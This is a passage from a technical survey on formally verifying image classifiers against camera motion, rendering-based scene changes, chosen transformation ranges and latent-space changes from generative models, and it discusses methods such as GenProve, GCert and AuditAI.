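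The only earlier method of this kind handled scenes made of triangles and could not rotate the camera. AbstractSplat was about 2 to 14 times faster in most comparisons, but the earlier method's average gap was smaller for larger movements. AbstractSplat can also vary the scene itself, as in one test where two trees could shift by up to a metre along one axis.

### From rendered images to a network's answer

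The first paper only computes image bounds. Ji and colleagues also feed the bounds into neural networks, and they add a second kind of scene, the neural radiance field (NeRF), in which a network gives the colour and opacity of every point in space. They report an over-approximation of up to 3 per cent compared with sampling, but in six of their nine splat tests the mean gap is more than twice the one found by sampling.

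In their most ambitious test, they moved a camera in a full circle around each of three splat objects, an aeroplane, a car and a truck, and ran a CIFAR-10 classifier on the images. They divided each circle into 62,832 pieces. For the aeroplane, seen from 40 metres away, each piece covers about 4 millimetres of the camera's path. The classifier was right on every sampled image in 96.0 per cent of the aeroplane's pieces, and the verifier proved it right in 74.5 per cent. The figures were 96.3 and 76.7 per cent for the car, and 71.8 and 31.9 per cent for the truck. Each object took between 15 and 19 hours.

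Most of the certified viewing angles show the aeroplane and the car from the side, where their shapes are easiest to recognise. A map of safe and unproved viewing angles is more useful to an engineer than a single radius of pixel noise, but it covers only one object on one background, at one distance and height.

Ji and colleagues also tested a network that estimates the camera's position and a YOLO2 object detector. For a truck in a NeRF scene, they proved that the position error stays within 20 per cent across 70.0 per cent of a 2-metre range, close to the 75.1 per cent found by sampling. For the aeroplane in a splat scene, they proved that the detector finds at least one box with confidence above a threshold across 51.4 per cent of a 6-metre range, compared with 81.5 per cent by sampling. A landing system has to perform both tasks, whereas most earlier proofs about geometric changes cover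 only classifiers.

### Smoothing over camera motion

Randomised smoothing can also cover camera movement if the classifier has a map it can use to produce new views. The map is a point cloud, a dense set of coloured points in space. For each pixel, the software finds all the points that project into it and takes the colour of the nearest one, so the new views show parallax and occlusion.

The first version of the method took a vote over images from random camera positions. The software draws every image directly from the map, so a movement of $\gamma$ followed by one of $\beta$ along the same axis gives the same image as a single movement of $\beta+\gamma$. The additive rule that fails for rotated photographs therefore holds here. But every vote needs a large number of new images and a complete map of the object. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations*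 (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this burden by adding noise to the pixels instead, as TSS does for rotations.

They draw the scene from a series of closely spaced positions and certify an L2 ball around each image. To cover the positions in between, they use the fact that a pixel keeps the same colour until another point of the cloud takes it over. If the spacing is smaller than the shortest movement during which any point keeps a pixel, each pixel changes at most once between two neighbouring positions. Every image in between then consists of pixels from one neighbour or the other. If the neighbours $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ are a distance $D$ apart, the squared distances from the in-between image to the two of them add up to $D^2$, so one of them is at most $D/\sqrt2$ away. The whole range is safe if all the images get the same label and

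$$\max_i \frac{\|x_i-x_{i+1}\|_2}{\sqrt2} < R,$$

where $R$ is the smallest certified radius. Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 80 per cent with only 30 per cent of the rendered images. The tests use MetaRoom, a collection of realistic indoor scenes, and move the camera along or around one axis at a time.

Another version needs only the points visible from one position, which a depth camera or a pair of cameras can supply. These points don't show what lies behind the visible surfaces, so the researchers also assume a limit on how much the pixels from the complete cloud can differ from those of the visible part. This assumption, rather than the map, accounts for occlusion.

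The certificates are statistical, and deterministic proofs on the same data cover far less. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and Zhao, 2023) computes linear pixel bounds from densely spaced projections of the point cloud. MetaRoom later became a set of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), with images of 32 by 56 pixels and networks of four and six layers. The typical ranges of camera motion in these problems are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the vibrations of any robot.

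*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) extends this research beyond labels to the actions that a robot chooses from its camera images.

### What each method assumes, and who has checked it

The homography is the easiest model to inspect, because an engineer can measure a camera's focal length and survey a runway. Durand and colleagues checked their slope limits numerically and tested their changes to the verifier, which supports the mathematics and the code. Each user would still have to establish that the scene at their location is flat enough.

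A point cloud avoids the flatness assumption, but its accuracy depends on the sensor and on how densely the points cover each surface. Hu and colleagues treat the projection as an oracle, which means they assume the images it produces are correct. A pole missing from the point cloud would also be missing from every image the certificate covers.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of reconstructed scenes is correct only if the scene accurately represents reality. They measure the difference between rendered and reference images. For the airport splats, the score is 18.8 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 11 per cent of the brightness range, or 29 of the usual 255 steps. For the aeroplane, it is 28 decibels, or about 10 steps. Both errors are larger than 8/255, the largest noise radius in the CIFAR-10 competition problems. One therefore could not expect the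 proof to survive after adding enough pixel noise to cover the rendering error.

These scores are also averages over chosen views, while a proof about the real camera would need a bound on the error at every position. *QuantileGS* (2026) takes a step towards this by proposing statistical bounds on the colour errors of splat renderings. Combining them with a deterministic proof would still give only a statistical guarantee about the real scene.

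The homographies, point clouds and splats in these studies also keep each surface's colour fixed as the camera moves. A wet runway or a polished aircraft looks different from each angle because its reflections move. Splats can normally change colour with the viewing direction, but Ji and colleagues left this out for simplicity. Only their NeRF scenes include these colour changes. A practical check would be to move a real camera through the certified range and count how many of its pixels fall outside the computed bounds.

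## How far a transformation may go before the right answer changes

A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. If a verifier proves that a network classifies the image as a 6 at every angle from 0 to 180 degrees, the proof may be sound, but it establishes that the network is wrong at 180 degrees. Rotation can also change the meaning of a road sign. An upward arrow on a round blue sign means "go straight ahead", but after a quarter turn the arrow points to the side.

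Choosing a parameter range therefore requires knowing which values occur in use and over which values the right answer stays the same. If a camera on a car never tilts by more than 3 degrees, a range of 3 degrees is enough, and the right answer for a digit is fixed throughout it because a digit keeps its meaning at much larger angles. A scanner that sometimes receives forms upside down is harder, because every angle can occur. Requiring the network to answer 6 for an upside-down 6 and 9 for an upright 9 would be contradictory, since the two images can look the same.

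### Letting the required answer change

The general form of the property, as given at the start, uses one set $Y$ of acceptable outputs for every parameter value. The repair is to let this set depend on the image and the parameter:

$$\text{for every } k \in B:\quad f(g(x,k)) \in Y(x,k).$$

When a 6 is rotated, we might require the answer 6 up to 60 degrees, accept any answer between 60 and 120, and require 9 from 120 to 180. Existing kinds of verifier can handle this with two ordinary proofs, one for each range that has a required answer.

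A label changes only at certain points, but a measurement can change continuously. Suppose a network estimates how far an aircraft is to the right of the runway's centreline, and the true distance in the original photograph is $p$ metres. If the camera moves $k$ metres to the right, the correct answer becomes $p+k$. With a permitted error of $\tau$, the requirement is

$$|f(g(x,k)) - (p+k)| \le \tau.$$

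A fixed requirement would instead keep the estimate within $\tau$ of $p$. If $\tau$ is 0.5 metres and the camera moves by up to 2 metres, any network that met this requirement would be wrong by at least 1.5 metres at the end of the range. A network that ignored the image and always returned $p$ would also meet it.

Linear bounds handle the changing answer well, because the bounds and the correct answer depend on the same $k$. For example, suppose a verifier shows that the estimate lies between $p+k-0.2$ and $p+k+0.3$ for every $k$ from −1 to 1. Subtracting the correct answer, $p+k$, leaves an error between −0.2 and 0.3, which proves the property. Intervals ignore this shared dependence on $k$, as they did with the sliding dot, and would show only that the error lies between −2.2 and 2.3.

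Ji and colleagues prove limits on how far a network's estimate of the camera's position can be from the true position. Durand and colleagues instead verify that the output stays unchanged, which suits their runway classifier as long as the movements are small. If the aircraft turned far enough for the runway to leave the picture, the right answer would change from "visible" to "not visible".

### When a network ignores too much

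A classifier can also be wrong because it fails to react to a change that matters. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls an image an invariance-based adversarial example if someone has altered it so that its true label changes but the network's output does not.

To find such images, they built a classifier that can also run backwards. It converts an image into a list of as many numbers as there are values in the image, uses some as the label scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked much like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first. The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, about the same as the widely used VGG-19's. A search on an ordinary network,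 ResNet-152, produced similar failures.

These networks had no special robustness training, and the researchers put no limit on the size of the changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) later connected the problem to robustness. At the extreme, a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless. A more realistic example is a classifier that first turns pixels with values below 0.5 black and those above it white. Small noise rarely pushes a pixel across the threshold, so this step makes the classifier very robust. But it can also turn a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person into the same picture.

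The same five researchers report a larger version of their experiments in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program looked for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit.

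Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A digit counted as relabelled if at least 70 per cent of its viewers agreed on a label other than the original.

| Permitted change | Altered by | Digits relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | program | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | hand | 26% |
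| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | hand | 88% |

In the second row, the successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that was proven robust at a radius of 0.4 for 87 per cent of MNIST test images. The network gave the original label for 96 per cent of the 100 digits that the program had altered within this radius, as the robustness property requires. But it agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent of those digits, and on 12 per cent of the 50 digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but the radius was large enough to include images for which the original label was no longer right.

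Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among the digits that the program successfully altered at a limit of 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people on 51 per cent, while five defended networks agreed on 8 to 27 per cent. Training against larger noise lowered agreement further. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training raised agreement, but networks trained against large noise still agreed with people less often than the ordinary one.

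These results do not mean that the usual proofs on colour photographs certify wrong labels, because the radius of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 common for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 misled people on CIFAR-10 images and 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, but both are larger than 8/255. The danger comes from widening a range without checking that the labels are still correct. For example, training a digit classifier to give the same answer at every angle would teach it to ignore the difference between a 6 and a 9.

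### How researchers have chosen ranges

Many published ranges are round numbers, such as the 30 degrees in DeepG's MNIST tests or the 5 degrees and 1 metre that Durand and colleagues used for benchmark images. Round numbers make it easier to compare methods, but they may not match the range that occurs in use or the range within which the right answer stays the same.

Sometimes the verifier determines the range, as when Mohapatra and colleagues report the largest change they can prove safe for each image. This range depends on both the network and the verifier. It could extend past the point where the label should change, and a better verifier would extend it further. *DeepCert* similarly reports how much haze a network withstands. A study of an aircraft that taxis using a camera, covered in a later section, trimmed the range of its image generator's inputs.

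In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) based their transformation ranges on what people can still recognise. They showed about 2,000 people photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight changes, including blur, frost and contrast, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.

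They did not set limits on the parameters themselves, because the same setting affects photographs differently. Brightening a dark image makes objects easier to see, but brightening one that is already bright makes them harder to see. They instead measured the visible change,

$$\Delta_v = 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x').$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established measure of image quality that equals 1 for a perfect copy. $\Delta_v$ is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image. Hu and colleagues sorted the image pairs by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

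For ImageNet photographs, the limit was 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost and 0.48 for random colour changes. For the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the limit for frost was 0.61. Each limit therefore applies to a particular collection of images and a particular task. For example, people might need clearer pictures to read a road sign than to notice a car.

Hu and colleagues then required classifiers to be as accurate within these limits as on unaltered images. None of the 13 classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some came close. With noise, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 fell from 99.53 to 99.08 per cent. They tested the classifiers by sampling, and the requirements concern average accuracy, so a classifier could meet them and still fail on individual images.

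This approach arguably comes closest to what people mean by an unchanged answer, but its limits depend on the experiment. With fewer participants, a real drop in accuracy might not be statistically significant, so the permitted range could be wider. VIF also suits changes like blur, noise and lighting, but not rotation or camera movement. To use a limit on $\Delta_v$ in a proof, an engineer would still have to work out which parameter values satisfy it for each image.

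A range can also come from physical tolerances. If a camera mount allows a tilt of 0.5 degrees, vibration adds 0.3 and the car rolls by up to 2 degrees on bends, the camera can tilt by up to 2.8 degrees. This gives the range of angles, but someone still has to check that the right answer stays the same across it.

### Operational design domains

An operational design domain extends this idea from one camera mount to all the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In aviation, developers must define such a domain for the machine-learning component itself, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The paper's 2025 preprint notes that developers get no further guidance on how to do this, and proposes a method.

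The rules were still in development in 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI in late 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply its general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence, including robustness tests, that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

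Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (August 2025) gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's list of documents, gives June 2027 as the target for the supporting information.

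Even a carefully written domain has to be converted into parameter ranges. A limit of 10 degrees on an aircraft's bank angle easily becomes a roll of up to 10 degrees either way, but a limit on visibility needs a calculation. Suppose we define visibility as the distance at which haze leaves 5 per cent of an object's contrast, and the contrast fades by the same share with every kilometre. If visibility is 5 kilometres, a runway 2 kilometres away keeps $0.05^{2/5}$, or about 30 per cent, of its contrast, which is a density of about 0.70 in the haze formula from the section on light.

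If visibility falls to 2 kilometres, the density at the runway rises to 0.95, and a pilot may barely see it. A classifier that reports whether the runway is visible should change its answer somewhere between these densities. Both conditions might belong to the operational design domain, so engineers can use the domain to decide which conditions to cover, but not to decide what the network should answer.

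### When harmless changes combine

Most published ranges that cover several changes form a box, with an independent interval for each parameter. Checking each interval separately is not enough. For example, suppose the strokes of a number on a sign are 3 pixels wide and 0.8 brighter than the background, and a person can read the number only if every part of each stroke is at least 0.1 brighter than the background. The permitted changes are rotation by up to 10 degrees, shrinking to as little as a third of the original size, and darkening to as little as a fifth of the original brightness.

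Shrinking leaves the strokes one pixel wide. A vertical stroke keeps its full contrast if it lines up with a column of pixels. If the number is also rotated, the stroke crosses from one column to the next, and where it lies between two columns, interpolation gives each only about half the contrast. A stroke 3 pixels wide avoids this loss because its centre still covers at least one whole pixel.

| Changes at full strength | Lowest contrast | Readable |
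|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.80 | yes |
| Shrinking | 0.80 | yes |
| Darkening | 0.16 | yes |
| Rotation and shrinking | 0.40 | yes |
| Rotation and darkening | 0.16 | yes |
| Shrinking and darkening | 0.16 | yes |
| All three | 0.08 | no |

The number stays readable under any one or two of these changes, but not under all three together. A proof over the whole box would therefore require the network to correctly classify images that people cannot read. If a verifier returned one of these images as a counterexample, the fault would lie in the choice of box rather than in the network.

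Limiting the darkening to a quarter of the original brightness would keep every image in the box readable, but it would also exclude large, dark numbers that people can read easily. It is better to join two boxes. One allows all the rotations and sizes but keeps at least a quarter of the brightness. The other allows darkening to a fifth but keeps the number at least two-thirds of its original size, so that the strokes are at least 2 pixels wide. Many verification methods already cut a box into pieces, so engineers could also leave out the pieces that contain only unreadable images.

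Mohapatra and colleagues measure the combined change by a norm of the parameters, which permits shapes other than a box. If we rescale each of the three changes to run from 0 to 1 and require their sum to be at most 1, we remove the unreadable corner, but we also remove every combination with two changes at full strength and keep only a sixth of the box's volume. A limit on the visible change in the final image would follow readability more closely. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of one parameter can depend on the values of others, although their experiments tested the eight changes separately.

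### Images that need a range of their own

The same range can also be safe for one image and too wide for another. Suppose a second photograph of the sign, taken at dusk, has a contrast of only 0.3. Darkening it to 20 per cent of its brightness leaves a contrast of 0.06, which is unreadable, whereas the first photograph still had 0.16. The first image stays readable down to 12.5 per cent of its brightness and the second only down to about 33 per cent. If both images share a limit of 20 per cent, the network would have to classify unreadable versions of the second correctly. Raising the shared limit to 33 per cent avoids this but leaves out many readable versions of the first.

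Some images also start close to another class. If the top of a handwritten 4 is almost closed, a little blur can make it look like a 9. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* expresses this as a separate limit for each image, the size of the smallest change that gives it a different label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}.$$

Here $y$ is the original label, $O$ is the label that people would choose, and $\bot$ means that they cannot assign one. The formula does not count changes that only make an image unreadable, so the range may have to stop sooner if every image in it must have a definite answer.

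A simple formula is unlikely to provide these limits. Suppose a distance measure placed every image closer to all images with the same label than to any image with a different one. We could then classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

People can still find the limits for particular images. Rotating an image by up to 90 degrees either way in steps of 5 degrees gives 36 altered copies. Five people judging every copy of 100 images would make 18,000 judgements, far fewer than the 80,000 that Hu and colleagues collected. They would have to check the intermediate angles too, because an image can become readable again as it turns. An 8 is still an 8 upside down, but on its side it looks like the infinity symbol.

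This quickly becomes impractical for several parameters. Ten steps along each of three parameters give 1,000 copies of each image, or half a million judgements for the same 100 images and five people. People may also disagree about the label near a class boundary. In that case $Y(x,k)$ can contain both answers, so the network may call a nearly closed 4 a 4 or a 9, but not a 2.

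## Proofs over the latent space of a generative model

No formula can turn the head in a photograph, because, as with a moving camera, the original picture doesn't show everything that comes into view. Some researchers therefore use a generator, a neural network that has learned from many photographs how to turn a few numbers into an image.

These numbers are the latent variables. In an autoencoder, one network (the encoder) compresses a photograph into a list of latent variables, its code, and a second network (the decoder) rebuilds the photograph from the code. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds random noise to the codes during training and keeps them close to a normal distribution, so points between two codes usually decode to plausible images too. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to produce images that a second network classifies as real photographs. It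 has no encoder, so finding the code of a given photograph requires a search or an extra encoder.

Suppose $e_1$ is the code of a face looking slightly to the left and $e_2$ is the code of its mirror image. The points on the straight line between them often decode to the same face at intermediate angles. If $g$ is the decoder and $f$ a classifier, the property to prove is

$$\text{for every } \alpha\in[0,1]:\quad f\big(g(e_1+\alpha(e_2-e_1))\big)\in Y.$$

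The decoder is now the transformation, and $\alpha$ is its only parameter. Since $g$ and $f$ are both neural networks, a verifier can treat them as one network, as Semantify-NN does with its extra layers for light and colour. Here, though, the extra layers contain learned weights instead of a known formula.

### Following a line through two networks

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents GenProve, a verifier for this kind of property. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) called an earlier version ApproxLine in their preprint *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*.

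The set of codes starts as a straight line. A weighted sum keeps it straight, but a ReLU bends it wherever a neuron's input crosses zero. The program cuts the line at each of these points, as a complete verifier can in the sliding dot example, and continues with the straight pieces.

The preprint illustrates the calculation with images that consist of only two values. The decoded images form a chain of four segments through the points (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The first three segments each correspond to 20 per cent of the original line, and the fourth to 40 per cent. At the next ReLU, the first value crosses zero halfway along the first and third segments, so the program splits each of these segments in two, giving six in total.

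The number of segments can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. If every layer doubled it, ten layers would produce 1,024 segments and thirty more than a billion. The problem is worse for decoders than for classifiers, because a decoder has to produce many different images along the line. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generators produce more segments.

GenProve limits the growth by replacing groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which record only the lowest and highest value of each neuron. In the example, a box from (0, 2) to (1, 4.5) can replace the first five segments, so the program stores four points instead of seven. It then uses interval arithmetic to pass the box through the remaining layers, while the long segment stays exact. The method is still sound because the box contains everything it replaces.

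The analysis also records what fraction of the original line each box or segment covers. Suppose the classifier answers "bald" whenever the second value is larger than the first. The box covers 60 per cent of the line, and the second value is larger everywhere in it. The segment covers the other 40 per cent, and the second value is larger on the first 70 per cent of it. The answer is therefore "bald" on exactly 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 88 per cent of the line.

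The box causes uncertainty if only part of it meets the condition. Suppose the answer is "bald" only when the second value exceeds the first by more than 2. The long segment now contributes 12 per cent. The box doesn't record where inside it the other 60 per cent of the line lies, so the program can only place the total between 12 and 72 per cent. Keeping all six segments would have given the exact figure of 65 per cent.

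Unlike the statistical certificates of randomised smoothing, these probabilistic bounds are certain, and the probability is the fraction of the line that has the property. However, equal steps along the line need not turn the head by equal angles. Suppose the head turns by 60 degrees in total, 40 of them in the middle tenth of the line. A classifier that failed on half of that tenth would be right on 95 per cent of the line but wrong for a third of the angles.

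### What GenProve proved

Mirman and colleagues tested the preprint's version on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "young". The images were 64 by 64 pixels, and each code had 32 or 64 numbers. The decoder had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute classifier had 24,676.

For 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one celebrity with the same attributes, the verifier bounded the share of the line on which the classifier's answers stay the same. On average the lower and upper bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and a pair took under 30 seconds. Without boxes, the verifier frequently ran out of memory. Random sampling often failed to reach the same precision within a minute, even though its bounds held with only 99.99 per cent confidence. The narrow bounds show that the verifier is precise, but they don't show that the classifier is reliable.

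Verifiers that enclosed the images in a single convex set proved nothing. As with hue, such a set also contains averages of the images, and the average of a face and its mirror image looks like a double exposure.

The head-turning test used one face and its mirror image, with four generators. Even with the worst generator, 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line. In another test, Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to one face. They found the direction for this change from the codes of 80,000 training photographs with and without moustaches. They proved that 30 attributes stayed the same, including "bald" and "young". The "no beard" attribute stayed the same for between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the line.

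On the remaining 16.5 per cent, the classifier may have mistaken a moustache for a beard, or the generator may have added a beard along with the moustache. Mirman and colleagues note that one can use such results to check a classifier with a trusted generator, to check a generator with a trusted classifier, or to check whether the two agree. If neither is trustworthy, a failure doesn't reveal which one is at fault.

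### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Verifying the joined network takes a lot of computation. The classifier receives only the decoder's reconstructions, which are often blurrier than real photographs, so the proof may not cover the original photograph. A poor decoder can also make a classifier look better than it is. If the decoder never draws glasses, for example, the verifier cannot detect classification errors caused by glasses.

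In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (LVM stands for latent variable model), Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid running the proof through the decoder. They divide the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into a list of features, and final layers, which turn the features into a label. They train a small invertible network, the encoding head, to convert the features into a code of the same length. To verify a set of codes, they run the encoding head backwards to recover the features and pass these through the final layers. The decoder only helps to train the latent space and displays any counterexamples.

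The table shows results for a classifier that predicts gender from CelebA faces, on the same 100 pairs of a face and its mirror image. The second column gives the number of neuron outputs in the network that the program has to verify.

| Method | Outputs in the proof | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
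| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| Largest decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head, codes of 32 numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding head, codes of 192 numbers | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Encoding head, codes of 392 numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The encoding head makes the proofs much faster and also works with larger classifiers. Hanspal and Lomuscio proved the property for 92 to 96 of 100 pairs for ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 networks on faces, traffic signs and rendered objects. By comparison, the published GenProve proved 23.8 per cent of such cases for a classifier with 64,000 neuron outputs, according to the figure they cite.

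However, the rise from 61 to 99 comes from a change in the set of inputs that counts as "this head, turned", not from faster proofs. The classifier and the pairs of photographs stayed the same, and the verifier settled every case with both the small decoder and the shortest encoding head, so loose bounds cannot explain the difference. With the decoder, the set consists of reconstructed images, and their poor quality may cause some of the failures. With the encoding head, it consists of features along a line that the classifier's own early layers helped to define, and there may be no real photograph that produces those features. Neither figure measures how many real turned heads the classifier would get right.

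Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge the concern that the test depends partly on the network being tested. They reply that the early layers and the encoding head together amount to an ordinary encoder. But their counterexamples show that the mismatch matters in practice. When they decoded the CelebA counterexamples and ran the whole classifier on the resulting images, only 34 per cent still caused an error, though a short search nearby then found a real failure in every case. For traffic signs, 85 per cent were valid from the start and 92 per cent after the search.

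The method also works best when few latent variables change. When all of them could vary independently, Hanspal and Lomuscio could prove robustness only up to a radius of 0.01, and for fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) use a similar shortcut in AuditAI, the method presented in *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*. AuditAI is meant to let an auditor check a list of named requirements before a company deploys a classifier. For example, a face classifier might have to stay at least 95 per cent accurate while the head is within a stated angle of the camera. The generator and the classifier share an encoder, and each requirement corresponds to one latent variable. To check a requirement, the verifier varies its latent variable and computes bounds through only the part of the classifier after the encoder.

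The shared network is trained to produce correct labels, tight bounds and good images at the same time. At a verified accuracy of 88 per cent on ImageNet, it tolerated changes 25 per cent larger, measured by L2 distance between images, than a network trained against pixel noise. The gains were 22 per cent for chest X-rays, 19 per cent for photographs of towers and 24 per cent for faces. An auditor cannot apply this version to a finished classifier without access to its internal layers, so the designer has to cooperate.

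These shortcuts could matter more for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by running a large network many times. A verifier that joined such a model directly to a classifier would have to follow the line through every run. The VAEs and GANs in these studies produce an image in a single run.

### Whether the head turns, and what else changes

A proof along a latent direction is useful only if we know what the direction changes. Mirman and colleagues support their claim that the head turns with sample images and earlier findings that VAEs can produce intermediate poses. Their attribute classifier cannot confirm this, because none of its 40 attributes describes head pose. If the generator had kept the head still and changed the background, all 40 predictions might have stayed the same.

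The two end images also differ by more than the angle of the head. Mirroring a photograph moves the hair parting to the other side and reverses the direction of the light, neither of which happens when a person turns their head. The images along the line between the two codes must therefore change in these details as well as in pose.

An average direction can combine attributes in a similar way. Suppose that everyone with a moustache in a collection is a man, but only 40 per cent of the others are. Subtracting the average code without a moustache from the average code with one gives a vector that also contains 60 per cent of the average difference between women and men. Mirman and colleagues added twice their moustache vector, which, with these made-up proportions, would move a face by 1.2 times the average difference between the sexes as well as adding the moustache.

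Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) raise this objection against GenProve in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*. They warn that gender may change along the line between two faces with different poses, and that the line between an upright image and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may pass through one rotated by 90. They also note that a suitable second photograph may not exist. For example, someone who wants to test a network on a photograph of a standing dog may have no picture of the same dog lying down.

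Their own method, GCert, requires latent directions to be independent, so that each changes only one thing, and continuous, so that the change is gradual. To find independent directions, Yuan and colleagues look at how the generator $G$ responds to a very small step $\Delta z$ from a code $z$:

$$G(z+\Delta z)-G(z)\approx J(z)\,\Delta z.$$

The matrix $J(z)$ contains the slope of every pixel with respect to every latent variable. Some latent directions change the image a lot, while others barely affect it. A standard matrix decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions that change the image most. To change only the eyes, GCert calculates the directions that affect the pixels around the eyes, then removes any component that would alter the rest of the image.

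Perpendicular directions don't necessarily have separate meanings, however. A single direction could both turn the head and darken the hair and still be perpendicular to all the others. The slopes also describe only a very small step, whereas the proof covers a longer line.

For continuity, GCert retrains the generator with an extra penalty. It draws two random codes $z_0$ and $z_T$, picks a point $z_t$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way between them, and penalises

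$$\big\|G(z_t)-\lambda G(z_T)-(1-\lambda)G(z_0)\big\|.$$

(The published formula has the opposite sign on the last term, but the accompanying explanation fits only this version.) The penalty discourages sudden jumps. If it fell to zero, however, the halfway image would be the average of the two ends, the same double exposure that made the convex verifiers fail. The generator's original training objective works against this by rewarding realistic images.

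*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) computes Lipschitz bounds for generators. Such a bound could replace part of GCert's continuity argument with a proof, but it limits how quickly the pixels change without constraining what the change means.

Yuan and colleagues measured independence and continuity only for rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing. They drew the smallest rectangle around the object in each image and checked, for example, that the rectangle's size stayed the same as the object rotated. They could not test scaling against shearing this way, because shearing also changes the rectangle. For continuity, they sampled points between two images and checked that none differed from either image by more than the two images differed from each other. Every check passed. For faces, they had no correct answer to compare against, so they give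 sample images as evidence.

This weakens the interpretation of GCert's results for a network that decides whether two photographs show the same person. GCert changed one photograph in each of 100 pairs and bounded the share of the line on which the decision stayed the same.

| Change to one face | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the head | 97.6% | 100% |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
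| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The low figures for the eyes may reflect a weakness in the network. But if the generator also changed the person's identity, "different person" would sometimes be the right answer. Asking people to compare the images at the two ends of each line would help distinguish these explanations.

In GCert's comparison with DeepG on rotations of up to 30 degrees, the average gap between a pixel's lower and upper bounds was 0.075 for GCert and 0.120 for DeepG. But DeepG's bounds have to contain every image that the rotation formula produces, while GCert's only have to contain the images that its generator produces. GCert's narrower bounds therefore don't prove that it encloses real rotations better.

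The same framework covers weather, using generators trained on separate collections of photographs taken in different conditions. Yuan and colleagues proved that a network's steering decision stayed the same for 97.5 per cent of 500 road photographs, each 256 by 128 pixels, in light rain and for 70.9 per cent in heavy rain. The shares were 96.2 per cent in light fog and 61.7 per cent in heavy fog. "Light" and "heavy" are settings of 0.2 and 0.8 on the generator's own scale, which has no stated relation to millimetres of rain or metres of visibility.

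Hanspal and Lomuscio test more directly whether a line in latent space follows a change of pose. For traffic signs, clothing and three-dimensional objects, they made images with known intermediate poses, encoded them, and measured how far the codes lay from the line between the two extreme poses. The distances were small for most cases, and smaller after training that made the encoder and decoder closer to exact inverses. But they were not zero, so the verified line passes near the codes of the intermediate images but may not contain them. The published distances also exclude the CelebA faces, for which mirroring a photograph gives no images of the poses in between.

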